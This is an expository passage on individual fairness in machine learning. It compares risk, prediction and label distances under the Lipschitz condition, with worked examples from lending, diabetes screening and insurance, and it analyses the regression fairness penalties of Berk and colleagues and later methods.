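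Risk distance, |r(x) − r(x′)|, removes the effect of luck, but nobody can observe it. *Fairness and Risk* (Baumann and Loi, 2023) traces this difficulty to the reference class problem. An insurer that knows only a client's age can estimate the risk of people that age, and one that knows only that the client is a man can estimate the risk of men. The client belongs to both classes and may have a different risk in each, so "equal risk" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which features to use.

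Prediction distance, |s(x) − s(x′)|, is the only version a lender can calculate for new applicants. It needs just a trained model, but the model's errors carry over into the distance. In the example, the model scores Tara 0.08 higher than Sam, although their risks were equal.

### What risk distance requires

Assume for now that the lender has settled on its features and somehow knows everyone's true risk. Let p(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x gets a loan. The Lipschitz condition becomes

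|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ |r(x) − r(x′)|.

If two applicants have the same risk, the right side is 0, so the left side must also be 0, and the applicants must have equal chances however else they differ. In other words, p(x) = g(r(x)) for some function g. The lender may use income, debts and payment history to work out the risk, but must otherwise ignore them. A 23-year-old nurse with no credit history and a 60-year-old who once defaulted and recovered must have equal chances if each has a risk of 0.10.

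The condition also limits how steeply g can change. If applicants' risks run from 0.02 to 0.40, their chances of approval can differ by at most 0.38. A lender that always approves the safest applicants must therefore approve the riskiest at least 62% of the time. Few lenders would accept that, so somebody has to multiply the risk gap by a constant before using it as a distance. With a constant of 5, a risk gap of 0.20 is enough to permit any difference in treatment. Data cannot determine this constant, just as they cannot determine the scale of a feature distance.

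Some perverse rules also satisfy the condition. If the lender sets p(x) = r(x), every pair of applicants passes, even though the lender approves applicants with a 0.40 risk of default four times as often as those with a 0.10 risk.

Risk distance can also require using protected attributes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compared reoffending rates among women and men in Broward County who had the same COMPAS score. Among those who scored 7, fewer than 50% of the women and more than 60% of the men reoffended. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. COMPAS scores don't account for sex, so a distance based on them is 0 between some women and men whose risks differ. To treat equal risks equally, a court would have to take sex into account, as Wisconsin does by using gender-specific tools. The designer of a feature distance can give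 sex a weight of 0, but leaving sex out of a risk distance makes the risk estimates less accurate.

### When a model supplies its own distance

Since true risk is out of reach, the obvious replacement is the model's own score. But if the score is also the treatment under examination, the condition reads

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ |s(x) − s(x′)|.

If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores, the fairness condition only requires that difference to be no larger than itself, so every model passes. A model that added 0.3 to the score of every Black applicant would pass, because the addition would increase the distance between Black and white applicants by exactly as much as the difference in their treatment. Baumann and Loi describe a similarly empty test in insurance. If an insurer sets premiums by age and sex, and an auditor compares only clients of the same age and sex,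 everyone in each comparison necessarily pays the same premium.

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) start with a model and look for a metric under which it is fair, because people may find it easier to judge a proposed metric than to build one. Many metrics qualify, since increasing the distances only loosens the fairness condition. They therefore look for a minimal metric, whose distances can't be reduced without making the model violate that condition.

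If every metric is allowed, the only minimal one is provably the gap between the model's outputs. A metric that gives any pair of individuals a smaller distance than the gap between their outputs fails the fairness condition for that pair. Any other metric that differs from the output gap is larger than necessary for at least one pair. The minimal metric doesn't help in judging the model, because it is as complicated as the model itself.

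The method becomes informative when the search covers only metrics that combine weighted differences in individual features. For a linear model, Yeom and Fredrikson prove that the minimal metric of this kind adds up the differences, each weighted by the size of the model's coefficient. Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default as

0.30 − 0.02 × income (in $10,000) + 0.04 × missed payments + 0.06 if the applicant rents.

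The minimal metric is then

d = 0.02 × (gap in income) + 0.04 × (gap in missed payments) + 0.06 if only one of them rents.

Renting therefore counts as much as one and a half missed payments, or $30,000 of income. Tenants, regulators and the lender can argue about whether that is reasonable without first agreeing on their own metric. A model that is fair under a metric with no weight on race must treat people the same if they differ only in race, so the metric also shows whether the model uses race directly, though not whether another feature, such as renting, acts as a substitute for it.

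This metric is looser than the model's output gap. If one applicant earns $20,000 more than another and has missed one more payment, the two differences cancel and the scores are equal. Their distance under the metric is still 0.08, because the metric adds the differences without letting one offset another.

Minimal metrics are hard to compute for neural networks, so Yeom and Fredrikson take the metric of a linear model trained on the same data, rescale it, and make the network satisfy it through randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to a person's features and runs the network on many noisy copies. The probability of each decision is the share of copies that receive it. Two people with similar features have similar collections of noisy copies, and so similar probabilities. On four real datasets, networks smoothed with one kind of noise were often about as accurate as the originals.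 The approach gives the lender a metric that people can inspect and a guarantee that the network satisfies it.

Another way to avoid circularity is to take the distance from a second model. A model can then fail the condition, but the condition tests only whether the two models agree. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, asks how anyone would know that the second model is fair. Checking it with the same condition would require a third model, and exempting it would mean using an unchecked algorithm to check another. Eva also objects that many models can be equally accurate while using the data differently. One might score Sam and Tara 0.10 and 0.11, while another scores them 0.10 and 0.30, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either distance.

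Eva makes these objections to metrics built from a model's predictive features, but they apply equally to a metric built from its predictions. When two good models disagree about an applicant, the disagreement is still a useful warning, even though it can't show which model is wrong.

### The argument for going by risk

In many decisions, risk largely determines whether an action will do more good than harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore argue that it is often best to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. The reasoning is clearest for diabetes screening, an example from Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), who rewrote *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* with a broader argument. Suppose early treatment is worth 50 times as much to a patient with diabetes as the test costs in money, time and discomfort. In units of that cost,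 the expected benefit of screening someone with risk r is

50r − 1,

which is positive when r is above 2%. Screening everyone above that threshold and nobody below it is the best policy for each patient, and so for the population as a whole. Any rule that treated two patients with a 5% risk differently would give one of them the worse decision.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues then show how equal screening rates would harm some people in both groups. In a survey of about 15,000 American adults, diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). Medical researchers had suggested screening people whose risk of diabetes was above 1.5%, a threshold that 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans exceeded. Screening 75% of each group would mean raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans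 would miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would have one they were better off without.

The argument for a single threshold depends on costs and benefits being the same for everyone. Suppose two patients each have a 1.8% risk, but treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test to one and 80 times to the other. In units of the test's cost, screening has an expected value of −0.10 for the first patient and +0.44 for the second, so only the second should be tested, even though their risks are equal.

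Risk distance is also harder to use when resources are limited or when a decision about one person affects others. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention lenders with more qualified borrowers than money to lend, and colleges where a diverse student body may benefit every student. In 2018 they acknowledged that deciding by risk would not suit every case. The 2023 version puts more weight on judging each policy by its consequences. One of its main examples is college admissions, where places are scarce and people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. These difficulties weaken the case for risk distance as a general rule, but the case remains strong for decisions like diabetes screening.

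### Why a hard cut-off breaks the condition

The argument for deciding by risk leads to a threshold, but a fixed cut-off violates the Lipschitz condition even when distance is measured as the difference in risk. If a lender approves everyone with a risk score below 0.50, applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart but get opposite decisions. Multiplying all distances by 50 would make this pair satisfy the condition, but applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 would need a multiplier of 500, and no fixed multiplier is large enough for every possible pair.

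"Treating similarly risky people similarly" can mean two things. Corbett-Davies and Goel use it to mean holding everyone to the same standard, so that people with equal risk get the same decision. The Lipschitz condition also requires that people with nearly equal risk be treated similarly.

A lender can meet the stricter demand by adding random noise to each score before applying the cut-off. The table shows the chance of approval at four scores, using the noise distribution for which Yeom and Fredrikson prove that the Lipschitz condition always holds.

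| Rule | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off at 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, distance equal to the score gap | 78% | 51% | 49% | 22% |
| Noise, distance 10 times the score gap | 100% | 59% | 41% | 0% |

With the smaller distance, the lender refuses 22% of its very safe applicants and approves 22% of its very risky ones. With the larger distance, the noise hardly affects either group, but two nearly identical applicants in the middle have approval chances that differ by 18 percentage points.

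A gradual rule need not lose much expected value, because mistakes near a well-chosen threshold do little harm on average. In the diabetes example, screening someone with a 1.9% risk has an expected value of −0.05, a loss of one twentieth of the cost of a test. If the chance of screening rose steadily from 0 at a risk of 1.5% to 1 at a risk of 2.5%, no patient's expected loss would exceed about 0.03. In lending, however, a borderline decision that makes almost no difference to the lender may matter a great deal to the applicant. This strengthens the case for a gradual rule, although some applicants will reasonably object to a lottery.

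### Merit and past injustice

Another argument for outcome distance appeals to merit. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies decision-makers who learn as they go, such as a bank that finds out who repays by making loans. While learning, standard methods sometimes choose a less qualified applicant over a better one. Joseph and colleagues forbid this with a rule called weakly meritocratic fairness, which requires that an applicant's chance of selection be at least as high as that of anyone with equal or lower expected quality.

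The merit rule gives two applicants of equal quality equal chances, because neither may have a lower chance than the other. When quality means a low risk of default, the rule makes decisions depend on risk alone, as risk distance does. But some decision rules satisfy one requirement but not the other.

| Decision rule | Satisfies the condition under risk distance | Satisfies the merit rule |
|---|---|---|
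| Hard cut-off on true risk | No | Yes |
| Chance of approval equal to the risk of default | Yes | No |
| Chance of approval of 1 minus the risk of default | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of every applicant | Yes | Yes |

The bank doesn't know anyone's true quality, so the algorithm of Joseph and colleagues calculates a range for each applicant that very probably contains it. Applicants with overlapping ranges get the same chance, as do applicants connected by a series of overlaps. For example, three applicants with ranges of 0.70 to 0.80, 0.78 to 0.88 and 0.86 to 0.96 all get the same chance, even though the third is almost certainly better than the first. The bank may favour one applicant over another only when it can tell them apart with confidence, which is more cautious than treating each score as exact.

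The bank gives up some profit by being cautious while the ranges are wide. Joseph and colleagues compare its total profit with that of a bank that knew everyone's quality from the start. They prove that the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. The proof assumes that expected quality is a linear function of the features.

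In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues interpret merit as an "implicit and coarse fairness metric". This is label distance, which is 0 between two people who will both repay or both default, and larger between a repayer and a defaulter. Later they describe meritocratic fairness as using expected reward for the metric, which corresponds to risk distance and matches the definition of Joseph and colleagues. "The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning" also defines quality by the true label, as label distance does.

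Umar repaid and Tara defaulted, even though his risk was six times hers. A bank that preferred Tara would therefore wrong Umar if we judge them by labels, but a bank that preferred Umar would wrong Tara if we judge them by expected quality. Expected quality is the better reading, since no bank can know in advance who will be lucky.

Using merit as the metric removes the need to find one, but Gillen and colleagues object that it also makes fairness depend on the model's predictions. A college might want to favour disadvantaged applicants to make up for historical discrimination, even if it expects them to get lower grades. A regulator might want a metric that includes only attributes people can change, which would exclude race, age and sex. The Lipschitz condition allows both aims, but only if the metric is separate from predicted performance.

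Fleisher adds that oppressive social structures affect who has merit, so a method that rewards merit will probably reproduce the biases that fairness research tries to reduce. Joseph and colleagues say that their definition does not correct for past inequities. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to present differences in reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call a model unfair for measuring those differences accurately.

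Corbett-Davies and Goel's answer works better for scores than for decisions. Suppose discrimination left an applicant's family without savings, which raises her risk of default from 0.08 to 0.15. The score of 0.15 is accurate, and it is useful to her because a default would bring fees and damage her credit. It is still an open question whether the lender should refuse her, relax its standard or ask the government to guarantee part of the loan. Using risk distance settles that question by requiring the lender to treat her like every other applicant at 0.15. Yet Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that different lending standards for different groups might improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

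### Insurance premiums and solidarity

Insurers have long charged people according to risk. Defenders of this practice appeal to actuarial fairness, the principle that each client's premium should equal the client's expected claims. A driver with a 2% yearly chance of a $10,000 claim pays $200, and a driver with a 5% chance pays $500. Under community rating, everyone pays the same amount, which is $350 if there are equal numbers of both kinds of driver.

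| Scheme | Lower-risk driver | Higher-risk driver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial fairness | $200 | $500 | $300 |
| Partial subsidy | $275 | $425 | $150 |
| Community rating | $350 | $350 | $0 |

The drivers' expected claims differ by $300. If that is the distance between them, all three schemes satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and all three collect the same total. Under risk distance, an insurer cannot charge two equally risky drivers different premiums, but the metric does not determine how much safe drivers should contribute to the costs of risky ones.

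Baumann and Loi treat that as a question about solidarity. In chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, which every insurance scheme achieves to some extent. In risk solidarity, people with low risks also subsidise people with high ones. They argue that private insurers can't be expected to provide risk solidarity, because their safer clients are free to leave. If the $200 drivers refuse to pay $350, only the $500 drivers remain and the premium must rise to $500. A government can prevent this by making insurance compulsory or paying for it from taxes, as many do for health care. Baumann and Loi also grant that some people are not responsible for their high risks, which can be a moral reason to subsidise them.

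Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that the choice of measure should follow from the purpose of the scheme. If health insurance is meant to give everyone access to treatment, the measures should be how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. They think chance solidarity fits most other insurance, including car insurance, but note that the least advantaged might be better off with larger subsidies. Risk distance suits car insurance because people have already decided, for other reasons, that drivers should pay according to risk.

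Label distance suits neither kind of scheme. Baumann and Loi reject any test that sorts drivers by whether they later had an accident, because insurance exists to share the cost of that luck. Since nobody can observe individual risk, they propose a group test, which requires that men and women who pay the same premium have the same average claims.

### Base rates as a distance between groups

Averaging over a large group cancels most of the luck in individual labels. If 12% of a large group default, the group's average risk was close to 0.12, even though nobody knows the risk of any particular member. Eva uses such averages, called base rates, to define the distance between groups. Under a criterion called base rate tracking, the gap between two groups' average scores should equal the gap between their base rates. Eva splits this into two requirements, that the gap in scores should be no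 larger than the gap in base rates, and that it should be no smaller. The requirement that it be no larger is

|average score of A − average score of B| ≤ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

If 12% of group A and 8% of group B default, the groups' average scores may differ by at most 4 percentage points. Eva shows that this inequality is a special case of a Lipschitz condition for groups, with the gap in base rates as the distance and the gap in average scores as the difference in treatment. Eva proves this by substituting these two quantities into the general formula.

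The requirement that the gap be no smaller has a counterpart for individuals, which Eva calls the inverse Lipschitz condition. It requires treatment to differ by at least as much as the people do. Actuarially fair premiums satisfy both this condition and the original, because the gap in premiums equals the gap in expected claims. Community rating satisfies only the original. Eva thinks the inverse is just as plausible a requirement of fairness, since it would be plainly unfair to give women and men similar predictions of reoffending if women reoffended much less often. The same reasoning would count against community rating, so how convincing it is depends on whether the treatment is a prediction or a price.

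The conditions for groups and individuals have the same form, but neither implies the other. Suppose everyone in group A has a risk of 0.3, while half of group B has a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.5. Both base rates are 0.3, so base rate tracking requires equal average scores. Suppose also that a model gives everyone their true risk as a score, except that it raises any score below 0.3 to 0.3. Two people's scores never differ by more than their risks do, so the model satisfies the individual condition. But it violates base rate tracking, because the average score is 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

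Eva gives an example of the reverse failure, in which a model swaps the scores of a highly qualified applicant and a poorly qualified one in the same group. The group's average stays the same, so base rate tracking does not detect the swap. The individual condition would detect it if other well-qualified applicants kept their good scores. Eva replies that the individual condition requires a metric, which nobody has a principled way to choose, and that other group measures, such as error rates, would reveal the problem if many scores were swapped.

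The reply is convincing for large-scale manipulation, but a single swap barely changes a group's error rate and still wrongs the well-qualified applicant who gets someone else's score. Eva's criterion is more practical because an auditor can estimate base rates from records. True-risk distance protects individuals better, but it requires numbers that no auditor has.

### When outcome distance loses nothing

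Outcome distance is a perfect substitute for a well-chosen feature distance when risk is the only relevant ground for the decision and the decision-maker knows it exactly. Under those conditions, differences in features that leave risk unchanged are irrelevant, so an ideal feature distance would also place two people with equal risk at distance 0. The distance between any other two people would depend only on their risks. Someone would still have to choose the scale, including whether the difference between risks of 1% and 3% matters as much as the difference between 50% and 52%, but no further information about the people would help.

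Diabetes screening nearly satisfies the relevance requirement. Tests are plentiful, people broadly agree on the benefits and drawbacks, and one patient's test has little effect on anyone else. Lending is further from satisfying it, because past injustice, limited capital and effects on a neighbourhood can all be reasons to treat equally risky applicants differently. College admissions is further from satisfying it than lending.

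No real decision satisfies the requirement of exact knowledge, but it is possible to say how much an error costs. If every score is within ε of the true risk, then

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ |r(x) − r(x′)| + 2ε.

A decision rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under prediction distance therefore exceeds the limit set by true risk by at most 2ε. With prediction errors of up to 0.03, two applicants at equal risk could have chances of approval that differ by 0.06. A lender whose applicants' risks run from 0.02 to 0.60 might tolerate that. In diabetes screening, where the test becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.02, an error of 0.03 could reverse the decision. ε must also cover any errors in the recorded outcomes used to train the model, and a lender can't find those by checking its predictions against the same records.

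## Training a model on pairs with the same recorded outcome

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, used label distance in a penalty for training models on past records. They treated the label as the truth about a person's merit, and penalised a model for giving different scores to people who had similar labels but belonged to different groups, such as women and men.

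The method applies to linear and logistic regression. Both kinds of model compute a weighted sum of a person's features, w·x, and training has to find the weights w. A linear regression uses the sum itself to predict a number, such as the length of a prison sentence. A logistic regression treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds of a yes/no outcome and converts it to a probability. Training minimises

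ℓ(w) + λ f(w) + γ‖w‖.

The first term, ℓ, is the prediction error, measured by mean squared error for linear regression and log loss for logistic regression. The fairness penalty is f, and λ sets how much it counts. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps the model work on new data. All the penalties are convex, or bowl-shaped, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

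### Individual, group and hybrid penalties

The penalties compare cross pairs, which consist of one person from each group. Each pair has a weight k(y, y′) that is larger when the two labels are closer. For yes/no labels, the weight is 1 if the labels are equal and 0 if they differ. For numerical labels, which Berk and colleagues first rescale to have a standard deviation of 1, it is

k(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)²).

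Suppose prison sentences have a standard deviation of two years. A pair made up of a man and a woman whose sentences differ by one year has a weight of 0.78. The weight falls to 0.37 if the difference is two years and to 0.02 if it is four.

Writing s and s′ for the two people's scores, the individual penalty is

f₁ = average over all cross pairs of k(y, y′)(s − s′)².

The group penalty takes the average first and squares it afterwards:

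f₂ = [average over all cross pairs of k(y, y′)(s − s′)]².

Gaps in opposite directions can therefore cancel in the group penalty but not in the individual one. A hybrid penalty, for yes/no labels only, allows cancellation among people who share a label but not between labels:

f₃ = [average of s − s′ over cross pairs labelled 1]² + [average of s − s′ over cross pairs labelled 0]².

Take four borrowers, with label 1 for default and scores that predict default.

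| | Defaulted (label 1) | Repaid (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Group 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Two of the four cross pairs have equal labels. The defaulters' scores differ by 0.2 and the repayers' by −0.2. The individual penalty is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. The group penalty is 0, because the two gaps cancel. The hybrid penalty is 0.2² + (−0.2)² = 0.08, since each label has only one cross pair.

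The hybrid penalty is larger than the individual one only because their denominators differ. The individual penalty divides by all the cross pairs, including those with weight 0, so pairs that share a rare label have little effect on it. If 10% of each group defaults, pairs of defaulters make up 1% of all cross pairs and pairs of repayers 81%. Unequal scores among defaulters then barely change the penalty, even though a wrong prediction about a defaulter may be the costlier mistake.

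These penalties discourage a model from giving similar people different predictions but don't forbid it, so none of them is a Lipschitz condition. For yes/no labels, they put no limit on the gap between the predictions for a repayer and a defaulter. They also leave out pairs from the same group, although the individual penalty still affects how a model treats people within each group.

### The penalty for telling people apart

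Consider only the people with one particular label. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two groups' average scores among them, and V₁ and V₂ the variances of those scores. The gap in any cross pair is

s − s′ = (s − m₁) − (s′ − m₂) + (m₁ − m₂).

Squaring this and averaging over every cross pair removes the products of different terms, because deviations from an average sum to 0. The result is

average of (s − s′)² = V₁ + V₂ + (m₁ − m₂)².

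Only the last term compares the groups. The other two measure how much the model's scores vary among people in the same group with the same label. Suppose two defaulters in each group have scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The two groups' score distributions are identical, yet the average squared gap is 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0 = 0.045. To bring it to 0, the model would have to give all four defaulters the same score.

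*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same decomposition for a closely related penalty and gives a reason to keep the variances. In logistic regression the scores in the penalty are log-odds, and a penalty on only the difference in average log-odds can be zero even when the two groups' average probabilities differ. For example, if every defaulter in one group has log-odds of 2, their average predicted probability is 0.88. If half the defaulters in the other group have log-odds of 0 and half have 4, their average log-odds is also 2, but their average probability is 0.74.

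The full squared gap does capture it. For logistic regression, the inequality that Do and colleagues prove implies that the squared gap in average probabilities is at most one sixteenth of the average squared gap in log-odds. A small enough penalty therefore guarantees that the groups' average probabilities are close. This is a good argument for using the variance terms to achieve group fairness, but it doesn't make them a good measure of individual fairness, because two defaulters may have had very different risks when they borrowed.

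### How often equal risks produce equal labels

Because labels partly reflect luck, two people who each have a 0.7 risk of default get different labels 42% of the time if their outcomes are independent. The individual penalty does not apply to those pairs, even though the two people should get equal scores.

More generally, two people with risks r and r′ get the same label with probability

rr′ + (1 − r)(1 − r′) = ½ + 2(r − ½)(r′ − ½).

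The chance that two people have the same recorded outcome depends on how far each person's risk is from one half, not directly on the gap between their risks. Two people with risks of 0.9 and 0.6 have the same outcome 58% of the time, while two people who both have a risk of 0.6 do so only 52% of the time. On average, the penalty therefore gives more weight to the pair with different risks than to the pair with equal risks.

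Collecting more records averages out the random variation, but each pair's average weight still converges to the probability above, which is the wrong measure of similarity. Suppose half of each group has a risk of 0.9 and the other half has a risk of 0.6, and a model trained on squared error could learn these risks exactly. Both groups have the same distribution of risk, so there is no disparity to correct. With λ = 1, the individual penalty still moves the scores to about 0.82 and 0.68, which narrows the gap between higher-risk and lower-risk people from 0.30 to 0.14. The group and hybrid penalties would leave the scores at 0.9 and 0.6.

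### What the hybrid penalty compares

The hybrid penalty averages s − s′ over all cross pairs with a given label. Each person in a group appears equally often in these pairs, so the average is m₁ − m₂, the difference between the groups' average scores for that label. The penalty squares this difference for defaulters and for repayers and adds the two squares, so the variances don't affect it.

For scores that are probabilities, the hybrid penalty is 0 exactly when two conditions from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) both hold. Balance for the positive class requires both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and balance for the negative class requires the same among people who don't. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains that if scores can only be 0 or 1, these averages are the true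 positive rate and the false positive rate. The hybrid penalty is therefore a version of equal error rates for continuous scores.

The resemblance is weak once a lender applies a cut-off. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in average scores can be close to 0 when the gap in decisions is close to 1, and vice versa. If all the defaulters in one group score 0.51 and all those in the other score 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.50 refuses every defaulter in the first group and approves every defaulter in the second. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.60, the averages differ by 0.35, but the lender refuses the defaulters in both groups.

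Balance can also conflict with accurate scores. Suppose every borrower has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.5, and half of group A but only a quarter of group B has the higher risk. A model that gives everyone their true risk produces these averages:

| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Among defaulters | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Among repayers | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The hybrid penalty is about 0.013, although every score is correct. Scores are calibrated if, in each group, 30% of the people who get a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibrated scores can satisfy both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a geometric proof of this result. A lender that raises λ in the hybrid penalty must therefore usually accept that a score of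 0.3 no longer means a 30% risk in both groups.

### Why perfect and constant predictors both do well

A perfect predictor gives every defaulter one score and every repayer another, so all three penalties are 0 for yes/no labels. For numerical labels, the individual penalty is small but not 0. With perfect predictions, a pair adds at most 0.37, which happens when the two people's labels are one standard deviation apart. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties might look like an unusual measure of accuracy. They answer that perfect predictors almost never exist, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalty is lower for the one that treats similarly labelled people from different groups more alike.

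A constant predictor, which gives everybody the same score, also has a penalty of 0. As λ grows, training moves towards the best constant predictor. A low penalty may therefore come from a model that predicts the outcome almost perfectly or from one that gives everybody nearly the same score, and only the prediction error distinguishes the two.

In logistic regression, the penalty can fall without any change in decisions. Halving all the weights, including the constant term, halves everyone's log-odds and cuts the individual penalty by 75%. The ranking of people stays the same, and anyone whose predicted probability was above 0.5 is still above it, so a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve and refuse the same applicants. The probabilities become less accurate, so the prediction error limits how far training will shrink the weights.

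### The study of six datasets

Berk and colleagues tested the penalties on six datasets. The table shows how prediction error changed as they increased the weight on the individual penalty.

| Data | Outcome to predict | Records | Smaller group | Cost of reducing the individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 10,771 (gender) | Fairly steady |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate of a community | 1,994 | 227 (race) | Fairly steady |
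| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | 1,455 (race) | Almost none at first, then steep |
| Default | Default by Taiwanese credit card users | 30,000 | 11,888 (gender) | Almost none at first, then steep |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 12,079 (gender) | Fairly steady |
| Sentencing | Length of sentence given by a judge | 5,969 | 385 (gender) | Fairly steady |

The label is an odd measure of merit in some of these datasets. In the sentencing data, it is a judge's decision, which may be biased, and in the crime data, the "individuals" are whole communities.

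The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation both to choose γ for each value of λ and to measure error and fairness. This method divides the data into ten parts and, for each part, trains a model on the other nine and tests it on that part. For the three largest datasets, they used random samples of 30% to 50% of the records and repeated the experiment three times.

Berk and colleagues used a random sample of the cross pairs. The COMPAS data contain about 2.8 million, from which they drew 2,910, twice the size of the smaller group. They followed the same rule for the other datasets, which gave only 454 pairs for the crime data. They report that using more pairs did not substantially improve the results, and that large numbers of pairs made the solver for yes/no outcomes unstable.

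To compare datasets, they defined the price of fairness. Let w* be the model with the lowest prediction error when there is no fairness penalty. For any α between 0 and 1,

PoF(α) = [lowest ℓ(w) among models with f(w) ≤ α f(w*)] / ℓ(w*).

A price of 1.2 at α = 0.25 means that cutting the penalty to a quarter of its original value raises the error by 20%. The price can't be below 1, and it rises or stays the same as α falls.

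In the earlier example with risks of 0.9 and 0.6, the accurate model has a mean squared error of 0.165, because outcomes are partly luck. Cutting the individual penalty to a quarter moves the scores to 0.825 and 0.675, and the error becomes 1.03 times the accurate model's. Reducing the penalty to zero requires giving everyone a score of 0.75, and the error is still only 1.14 times the accurate model's. A small increase in error can therefore hide a large loss of information about individuals when the outcome is hard to predict.

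Of the six datasets, COMPAS and Sentencing had a low price of fairness, while the price for Communities and Crime and for Law School rose steadily as the limit tightened. On Default, the price rose substantially under the group and hybrid penalties but was much more stable under the individual one. Noisy outcomes or weak models may explain part of the low price on COMPAS and Default. Berk and colleagues note that linear models tend to predict default poorly in the Taiwanese data, and a model whose predictions are already nearly constant has little accuracy to lose.

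On most of the datasets, reducing the individual penalty lowered accuracy more than reducing the group penalty to the same level. This is expected, since for any given model the group penalty can't exceed the individual one. But on COMPAS and Default, reaching low levels of group unfairness sometimes lowered accuracy more than reaching the same levels of individual unfairness. The researchers attribute such reversals to overfitting, which was worse with the group penalty and led cross-validation to choose a larger γ.

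Berk and colleagues also compared a single model for everyone with separate models for the two groups. Separate models can't do worse on the training data, but on new data they barely improved the trade-off and sometimes worsened it. The price of fairness differed much in only two cases: a single model had a significantly higher price on Law School under the group penalty, and a substantially lower one on Adult under the individual penalty. They concluded that the trade-off depends on the domain and that few universal rules emerged from their results. The study used six datasets and only linear and logistic models, so it can't show which domains will have a low price of fairness.

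### Later penalties based on labels

Research since 2017 has kept the fairness penalty but changed what the penalty compares. A method by Do and colleagues still compares people with equal labels, but it takes a separate average for each label and each pair of groups, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The method handles more than two groups, and it also works for outcomes that are counts or have several categories. For continuous outcomes, it divides the labels into ranges and compares people within each range.

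They also avoid the instability that led Berk and colleagues to sample pairs. Because the scores are weighted sums, all the squared gaps can go into one matrix before training starts. On the Adult data, with 45,222 records, computing that matrix took 7 seconds and training took another 9. In tests that included both the individual and group penalties from 2017, the new method was generally among the best at reducing disparity between groups while preserving accuracy.

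Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, apply the individual penalty only to the part of a prediction that comes from protected attributes. They first remove the part of the other features that the protected attributes can predict, then give the protected attributes their own coefficients and shrink those. They divide the penalty by its value before shrinking, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and lets them combine it with other fairness measures.

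This removes the penalty for distinguishing between people in the same group, but it can also make the labels irrelevant. With a single protected attribute that has two values, the relevant gap is the same for every cross pair, so the pair weights cancel in the division and the measure is the square of the shrunken coefficient divided by the original one. With several protected attributes, the labels do matter. But the worked example of Scutari and colleagues reverses the 2017 rule by weighting each pair by |y − y′|, which is 0 for people with equal outcomes and grows as the outcomes move apart.

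In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict which patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure. Their penalty compares the average predicted probability among white patients who progressed with the average among Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients who progressed. It leaves out patients who did not progress, because missing a patient who needs intensive treatment is worse than a false alarm.

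Each group has its own penalty weight, chosen by random search according to how much the user values fairness relative to accuracy. Because the penalty is not squared, extremely large weights would make the model predict a probability of 0 for every white patient and 1 for every patient in the other groups. With equally large weights, the 2017 penalties would give all patients the same score.

In records of 67,901 patients, of whom 2,817 progressed, the best balance reduced the average gap in detection rates by 85% and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients disappeared, but the gap for Asian patients, who were 2% of the sample, fell only from 15 percentage points to 10. Other weights reduced that gap to between 2 and 4 points, but the detection rate among all patients who progressed was then 6 to 11 points lower.

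In small groups, an apparent gap may be due to chance, so the training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* puts less weight on gaps that random variation could explain. It also passes each raw score through a steep curve centred on the cut-off, so that the penalty reflects decisions more closely. With one choice of steepness, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.88 and 0.12, which turns a gap that had almost no effect on the 2017 penalties into a large one.

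### Penalties that leave labels out

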